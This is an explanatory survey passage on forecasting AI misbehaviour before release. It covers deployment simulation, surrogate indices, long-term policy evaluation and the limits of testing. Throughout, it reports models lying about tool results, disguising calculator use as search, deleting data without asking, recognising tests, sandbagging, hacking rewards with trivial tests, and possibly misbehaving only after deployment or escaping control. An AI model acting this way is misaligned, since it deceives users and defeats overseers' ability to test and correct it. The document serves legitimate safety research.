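Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine mostly concern deceptive or evasive behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes.

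The first test compared how often the simulation and OpenAI's existing evaluations correctly predicted whether a category would become more or less common. The existing evaluations use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the existing evaluations in 7. Three of the existing evaluations' six misses were ties on extremism, where neither the old nor the new model had failed on any prompt. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the existing evaluations 9 times.

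The size of the rates is harder to predict. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times worse. The table shows GPT-5.4's rates for six of the categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
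|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which no extrapolation from the previous model would have done. But its median error was about 1.5, and assuming that every rate stays as it was under GPT-5.2 also gives a median error of about 1.5, calculated from the published rates for all 20 categories.

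Williams and colleagues preregistered their scoring rule and the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the previous model's rates. The data did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on the average score, which gives the most weight to common categories and large misses. Its loss on fabricated facts roughly cancelled its gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. A copying error had made the simulation look better in an earlier version of the analysis by putting GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. The forecasts did beat those from the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes.

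The simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging, since operators most need to know about large changes. However, they can't tell before release which categories will change, so they can't restrict the method to the cases where it works best.

### Environment error and prefix error

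The simulation's largest failure was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a retrospective audit of simulated responses would have caught it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the behaviour would almost disappear, but it tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

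A forecast can fail because the prefixes are wrong or because the new model runs under different conditions in the simulation than in production. Williams and colleagues separated the two errors once GPT-5.4 had a log of its own. They write X → Y for model X responding to prefixes from model Y, and the total error is then a product:

forecast / real rate = [ (5.4 → 5.2) / (5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ (5.4 → 5.4) / real rate of 5.4 ]

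The first factor measures the prefix error, because only the prefixes change. The second measures the environment error by comparing GPT-5.4's real conversations with the responses it gave when its own prefixes were replayed. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the production system, and they have since fixed that software.

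OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, reduces the effect of such errors by comparing two simulations, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both respond to GPT-5.5's prefixes. An environment error that affects both models equally cancels out, but the prefix error doesn't, because neither simulation uses prefixes from GPT-5.6. The card also checks the environment by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own log, which gave a median error of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. An operator can run this check before release, but checking the prefixes requires a log from the new model, which is only available after release. OpenAI could not fairly validate its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the pipeline.

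Several things probably kept the prefix error small in chat. Many conversations are short. In a sample from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older ChatGPT models, about 67% had one or two user messages, so at most one earlier response came from the old model. With α = 0.05, the bound for such a prefix is 0.05. Successive GPT-5 models also resemble each other, and a new release probably doesn't change most of what people ask. The rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one did not noticeably improve the estimates.

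None of this has to hold for a long agent run. At the hundredth step, the prefix contains 99 earlier decisions by the old agent, and the bound at α = 0.05 is 0.99. A larger α is also plausible, because an agent's actions change the files or accounts that later steps depend on. Suppose the old coding agent asked before deleting files and the new one doesn't. A replay that starts just before the old agent asked can reveal the new behaviour, but one that starts fifty steps later puts the new agent in a workspace where the files still exist, so it can't show how the agent would act after deleting them. The log may also contain many awkward situations that only the old agent would have got into. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their chat results as evidence of robustness when a new model can do substantially different things.

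### Coding agents with simulated tools

Williams and colleagues extended the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using about 120,000 runs of GPT-5.4 by the company's own employees to simulate the internal deployment of GPT-5.5. A coding agent runs commands, edits files and contacts other services, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the very damage that the test is meant to predict. A second language model therefore simulates the response to each tool call. It has access to

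- the original run, so that a repeated command can get the same result, including temporary failures
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in a container where it can run commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only versions of network services.

To test realism, the researchers showed another model the shared prefix with a real and a simulated continuation, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time when the tool simulator had all four sources. Random guessing would give 50%.

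The method still regenerates only the final turn of each run and takes everything before it from the log. For a coding agent, one turn can include many tool calls, so this covers more than a single decision. Within the turn, the tool simulator acts as a world model, like ADWM, and its errors can accumulate. The prefix bias from earlier turns remains, and the discriminator's win rate near 50% doesn't measure it, because the two final turns being compared follow the same prefix. The original run is also less useful to the simulator when the new agent takes a different path, which is where accurate responses matter most.

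For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took the prefixes from a mixture of runs by GPT-5.5 and by a nearly final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Including prefixes from the new model reduces the prefix bias. If half the prefixes came from the new model, the bound on the bias would be half as large. This requires some real use of the new model, which a company can get from its own staff before a public release. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use.

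OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again held the earlier conversation fixed and regenerated the final turn, this time for 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for such serious actions, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. With counts this small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The judge chose the simulated continuation over the real one in 42.6% of comparisons. This is further from 50% than the first test's result, although the models, the tasks and the judge had all changed.

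The candidate model may also detect that it is in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, which came from a mixture of models. GPT-5.2 had mentioned being tested no more often in simulated ChatGPT conversations than in real ones. Excluding the tasks where either model voiced this awareness left a similar gap, with about 57% fewer serious flags for GPT-6 Astra than for the original runs, but this check misses any awareness that a model doesn't put into words. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the next version's system card, quotes the card as reporting more signs of evaluation awareness than before.

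The direction of the resulting bias is uncertain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about oversight respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test.

### Rare behaviour, and audits from outside

OpenAI estimates that deployment simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, replaying 200,000 prefixes would produce one case on average, and none 37% of the time. A service that handles a billion messages a day would still have 5,000 cases daily.

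Noticing a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, they assumed they would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000.

They suggest lowering the floor by replaying more of the prefixes that are likely to lead to failures, then correcting for the skewed sample. This is an easy form of importance sampling, because the operator chooses the sampling probabilities and each prefix needs only one known weight. This method can't find failures that occur only after prefixes missing from the old log.

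Outside auditors have no access to OpenAI's logs, so the researchers also tried the method on WildChat, whose users agreed to publish their conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes the test, in which newer models rewrote the final response in about 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private logs. Using WildChat, the researchers also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

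Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The method can also compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.97 with one from Petri, an auditing tool that generates artificial conversations, across the 11 models that appeared in both. Neither ranking measures how often the models misbehave in real use. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that their grader, an OpenAI model, may have favoured OpenAI's models.

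WildChat's prefixes come from models several generations old, but its conversations are short, so few of those models' responses remain in the prefix. This probably keeps the prefix error from being much larger. Forecast errors were about 37 times as large in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, as in the other categories. WildChat contains almost none of the long, tool-heavy work in which such behaviour tends to arise.

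## When the outcome that matters comes after the log ends

A shopping agent's log may cover a single order, while the company wants to know whether the customer will still be buying from it in a year. No logged run contains that outcome, however many runs there are. The estimators described so far correct for the difference between the old agent and the new one, but only for rewards in the log.

### What truncation costs

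In the simplest case, the same kind of reward keeps arriving after the log stops. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the operator adds up only the first T of them, the missing part is worth at most

γ^T + γ^{T+1} + γ^{T+2} + … = γ^T/(1 − γ)

For γ = 0.99, a log of T = 100 steps can miss about 37 out of a possible 100 in discounted return. Cutting an endless task off at 1/(1−γ) steps, the usual approximation, always leaves out roughly this share. With γ = 0.99, it takes 459 steps to reduce the missing part to 1. With γ = 0.999, a log of 100 steps can miss 905 out of 1,000.

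Truncation can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent earns a reward of 0.6 at every step, while another earns 0.5 for the first hundred steps and 0.9 after that. With γ = 0.99, the first agent has the higher discounted return when the log ends at step 100 (38.0 against 31.7), but the lower return over the whole task (60 against 64.6). Logging more hundred-step runs would only make the operator more confident in the wrong choice.

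An evaluator can account for rewards after the log ends by adding γ^T V̂(s_{T+1}), the discounted value that a fitted value function predicts for the state in which the run stopped. This works if the later states resemble logged ones and the environment's rules stay the same, as in the long-run setting of Kallus and Uehara. It does not work for a customer's loyalty a year later, because no logged step contains an example of it, and the operator then needs a second source of data.

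### Predicting the late outcome from early measurements

Cancer researchers often measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, first circulated in 2019, generalise this practice by combining several early measurements, called surrogates, into one forecast. They use two datasets. One is an experiment that compares the new policy with the old one but ends early. The other is a set of older records that contains both the surrogates and the late outcome, and it need not say who received which treatment. The method has three steps:

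1. In the older records, fit a prediction of the late outcome from the surrogates and people's background characteristics.
2. Apply this prediction to everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction under the old policy from the average under the new one.

Suppose customers in the older records who come back within a week spend $200 over the following year, and the others spend $50. If the new agent raises the share of returning customers from 30% to 40%, the index forecasts a gain of 0.1 × $150, or $15 per customer.

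The forecast is right under three conditions. The experiment must assign people to the two policies at random, or at least independently of anything unrecorded that affects the outcome. The surrogates must predict the late outcome equally well in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. The third condition, surrogacy, is the most disputed. It requires that the policy affect the late outcome only through the surrogates. Surrogacy resembles the Markov property, with the surrogates as the state at the end of the log and the index as its value function.

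Suppose the new agent brings customers back by sending them a coupon that expires after six days. If the extra visitors are people who would spend $50 a year anyway, the true gain is zero, but the index still forecasts a gain of $15. Athey and colleagues give the similar example of a clickbait advertisement, which raises clicks without raising interest in the product. Adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the site, would probably reduce the bias, since people who click by mistake tend to leave quickly.

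The index can fail even if the whole effect passes through the surrogate. People with more free time may come back sooner and also spend more later, so the older records overstate how much an extra visit increases later spending. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this kind of confounding can produce the surrogate paradox, in which a policy raises early engagement but lowers long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to data with unobserved confounding.

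### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, a randomised trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed them for 36 quarters. Over those nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. For the test, Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's late outcomes and learned the index from 13,725 people at three other sites.

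The table compares the index with the average effect observed so far, both in percentage points.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The early effect was almost twice the long-run effect because the programme's benefit faded. With six quarters of data, the index accounted for the fading and came within 0.3 points of the true figure, seven and a half years before the trial ended. But an operator at the time could not have known that six quarters were enough, and after two quarters the index was only 3.3. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a shared record of which surrogates have worked for which kinds of programme.

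Because the full data were available, the assumptions could also be tested. After six quarters, the programme had no detectable effect on employment beyond what the surrogates predicted, so the surrogacy assumption passed. The comparability assumption failed because Riverside differed from the other sites by a small but statistically clear 1.1 points. An operator with only the two partial datasets can't run either test.

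Most of the precision also comes from the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The index's standard error was 0.6 points, half that of the full trial, because a prediction leaves out the unpredictable part of each person's outcome. This standard error doesn't account for the possible bias.

### When early and late effects disagree

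Online platforms face this problem whenever they change a ranking algorithm. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

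The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the rankings shown to a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the reverse when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

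The evidence that such reversals are rare comes from a selective record. Long experiments are expensive, so platforms tend to reserve them for their most significant changes. Teams usually end ordinary experiments early if the effect is very large, and they end clearly harmful ones especially quickly, so there is less evidence about harmful changes than about beneficial ones. Sigerson and colleagues also found that an index works well only for changes like those it was learned from. The simplest surrogate, the short-run version of the late metric, is often hard to outperform but can do badly when a platform makes a radical change, which may well include replacing the language model behind an agent.

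A platform can learn the index from past experiments instead of ordinary records, which reduces confounding. The platform needs at least as many long experiments as the index has surrogates, and few have enough. Chance also creates a false relation between early and late effects, because both look larger if the treatment group happens to contain more active users. This happens even in a placebo experiment, where nothing changed. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

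A further difficulty is that a new agent keeps serving customers after the experiment ends. This violates surrogacy, because the agent affects the late outcome through later interactions as well as early ones. An index learned from old records estimates V^μ, the value if the old policy continues, but the operator wants V^π, the value if the new one does.

### Using the old policy's late outcomes

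Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, relax surrogacy by also using the old policy's logged actions. Their method, LOPE, evaluates a single decision, such as which playlist to recommend. It divides the expected late reward into a part g(s) that the early rewards s predict and a part h(a, s) that still depends on the action. Leaving out background characteristics, the estimator is

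v̂ = (1/n) Σ_i { w(s_i) × [ r_i − ĥ(a_i, s_i) ] + ĥ(π) }

Here r is the late reward, ĥ is a fitted version of h, and ĥ(π) is its average under the new policy. The weight w(s) is how often the early result s occurs under the new policy divided by how often it occurs under the old one. It equals the average one-step ratio among logged cases with that result, so it varies less than the individual ratios. A state ratio varies less than cumulative ratios for the same reason.

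In the running example, the new policy picks the first action 90% of the time instead of 50%, and the early result is success or failure. Success occurs 56% of the time under the new policy and 40% under the old one, so a success has weight 1.4 and a failure 0.73. Weighting by the early result instead of the action reduces the mean squared weight from 1.64 to 1.11.

Suppose that half the customers with a successful order and 20% of the others are still active a year later, but the first action is a pushy offer that lowers both rates by 10 points. The new policy then keeps 27.8% of customers and the old one 27.0%. A surrogate index fitted to the log gives 31.1% for the new policy, which overstates its advantage fivefold, because the index leaves out the offer's direct harm. LOPE gives 27.8% if ĥ includes the 10-point difference between the actions.

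With accurate weights, LOPE is unbiased if surrogacy holds or if ĥ correctly estimates the differences between actions for each early result, even if its overall level is wrong. In simulations that violated surrogacy, LOPE's mean squared error was 71% lower than the surrogate method's with 1,000 records, and 36% lower than the doubly robust estimator's with 200 records.

LOPE's gain was smaller on real data. Saito and colleagues used a three-week trial of three recommendation policies on a music streaming platform with about four million users, and predicted listening in week three from week-one data and older logs. The doubly robust estimator's mean squared error was 9% to 15% higher than LOPE's, and the surrogate method's was 11% to 19% higher. Three weeks is short for a test of long-term prediction, and LOPE still depends on early and late rewards behaving as they did in the older log.

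*Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) addresses policies that keep making decisions after the short trial, and notes that little earlier work exists on the problem. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) combines a short trial of the new policy with full-length runs of the old one, and proposes two estimators, one based on weighted regression and one with a doubly robust form. An operator could use such methods to estimate an agent's long-run value, but only after releasing the agent briefly.

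### What more data can mend

Three problems can make a long-run estimate wrong, each with its own remedy. The first is a statistical problem in which the log has too little data about late steps. Longer runs help, and so do estimators that pool similar states or use early signals to reduce noise.

If the logged reward isn't what the operator wants, a larger log or a better estimator only improves the estimate of the wrong quantity. Measuring the real outcome can help. Sigerson and colleagues found that even a few long experiments are enough to check an index, though usually too few to learn one from.

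The agent may also act differently once deployed, or late in a run. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give the example of HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them several months after a firmware update. HP had programmed the delay, which made the change harder to detect. Formally, such a machine still follows a single history-dependent policy, but the tests don't include the histories that trigger the second behaviour. This is a failure of overlap, and more tests of the same kind don't fix it.

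Kovařík and colleagues show how much ignoring this possibility can change a safety estimate. Suppose a coding assistant is equally likely to be safe or misaligned, and a misaligned one writes insecure code in 1% of tasks, whether or not the task is a test. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant writes insecure code only after deployment, it passes every test, and the odds stay even.

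In its research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, the UK AI Security Institute asks, as an open question, whether researchers can deliberately write a policy that misbehaves only after k steps, or after collecting k units of reward, and whether they can train a model to behave this way. Either would serve as a test case for long-horizon deception. The institute says it knows of no prior work on this.

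In test runs shorter than k steps, this policy behaves exactly like a harmless one, so no estimator can distinguish them. An operator with access to the agent could detect a policy that simply counts steps by feeding it long invented histories, but this would miss an agent that can tell invented histories from real ones. Deployment simulation uses real histories, but they usually come from an earlier model.

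### The argument that long-term planners cannot be safely tested

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that testing cannot establish the safety of sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They define long-term planning agents as systems designed to prefer plans that better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Their main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its reward over a long period.

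If people can withhold that reward, the agent has an incentive to stop them. A test for this tendency must give the agent either a real opportunity to escape control, which is dangerous because the agent may succeed, or a simulated one. A capable agent may recognise the simulation and behave well in order to be deployed. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build such agents above some level of capability, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

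In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that making the simulation more convincing would work until an agent recognised it as a simulation. Years of successful experiments on weaker agents would then provide no evidence about the first agent able to recognise the test. During OpenAI's simulated coding runs, GPT-6 Astra made remarks about being tested, which gives some support to this worry.

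Kovařík and colleagues take a less pessimistic view and ask what tests can achieve against a strategic agent. The answer depends on whether the agent can distinguish tests from real use. Suppose it can't, and that the developer runs 1,000 tests, cancels the release after a single failure, and otherwise uses the agent 10,000 times. An agent that misbehaves with probability p each time then causes an average of

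10,000 × p × (1 − p)^1000

harmful acts after release. This is largest when p is about one in a thousand, where it comes to 3.7. An agent that misbehaves more often probably fails a test, and one that misbehaves less often does little damage. Indistinguishable tests therefore limit the expected number of harmful acts, even for an agent that chooses p to cause as many as possible. A limit of 3.7 may be acceptable for insecure programs that a reviewer can still catch, but it is no comfort if one act is enough for the agent to escape control.

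A developer can also try to show that the agent lacks the ability to deceive its testers. Google DeepMind made such a safety case, which *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes. The reviewers found that nine of the safety case's 11 situational awareness tests measured the same skill, which was noticing that a task required changing a configuration file. The safety case also gave no argument for ruling out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Even a sound case of this type would no longer hold once a model could defeat the tests, so it would not cover the agents that Cohen and colleagues have in mind.

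The strongest part of their argument is that passing a test is weak evidence when an agent can recognise tests and benefits from passing them. It doesn't show that every long-term planner would try to escape. Cohen accepts that some would be harmless and that a ban would stop some of those too, because nobody yet knows how to tell them from the dangerous ones. He would exempt systems that only imitate people, and he considers agents safer if their rewards end before their actions can affect the outside world.

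### Training without long-run outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes the incentive to plan for later rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, so an early action can gain from making later rewards easier to collect. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, uses only

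r_t + A_t

where A_t is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, which almost any code would pass. It earned high rewards for code that did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA-trained model earned lower rewards but wrote better code. In a small grid world, ordinary training produced an agent that blocked a camera to score twice, while training with MONA did not.

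The method cannot prevent an agent from gaining undeserved approval with a single action, such as flattering a user. It also does not guarantee that the agent has no long-term plans from other parts of its training. The agent may miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited.

The overseer's approval is itself a surrogate for the late outcome, so someone still has to check whether it predicts that outcome. An operator who uses MONA can do this by comparing the overseer's forecasts with long-run results. But feeding those results back into training risks restoring the incentive for multi-step cheating that MONA was meant to remove. When Farquhar and colleagues let the approval depend on what the agent's actions led to, that cheating could return.
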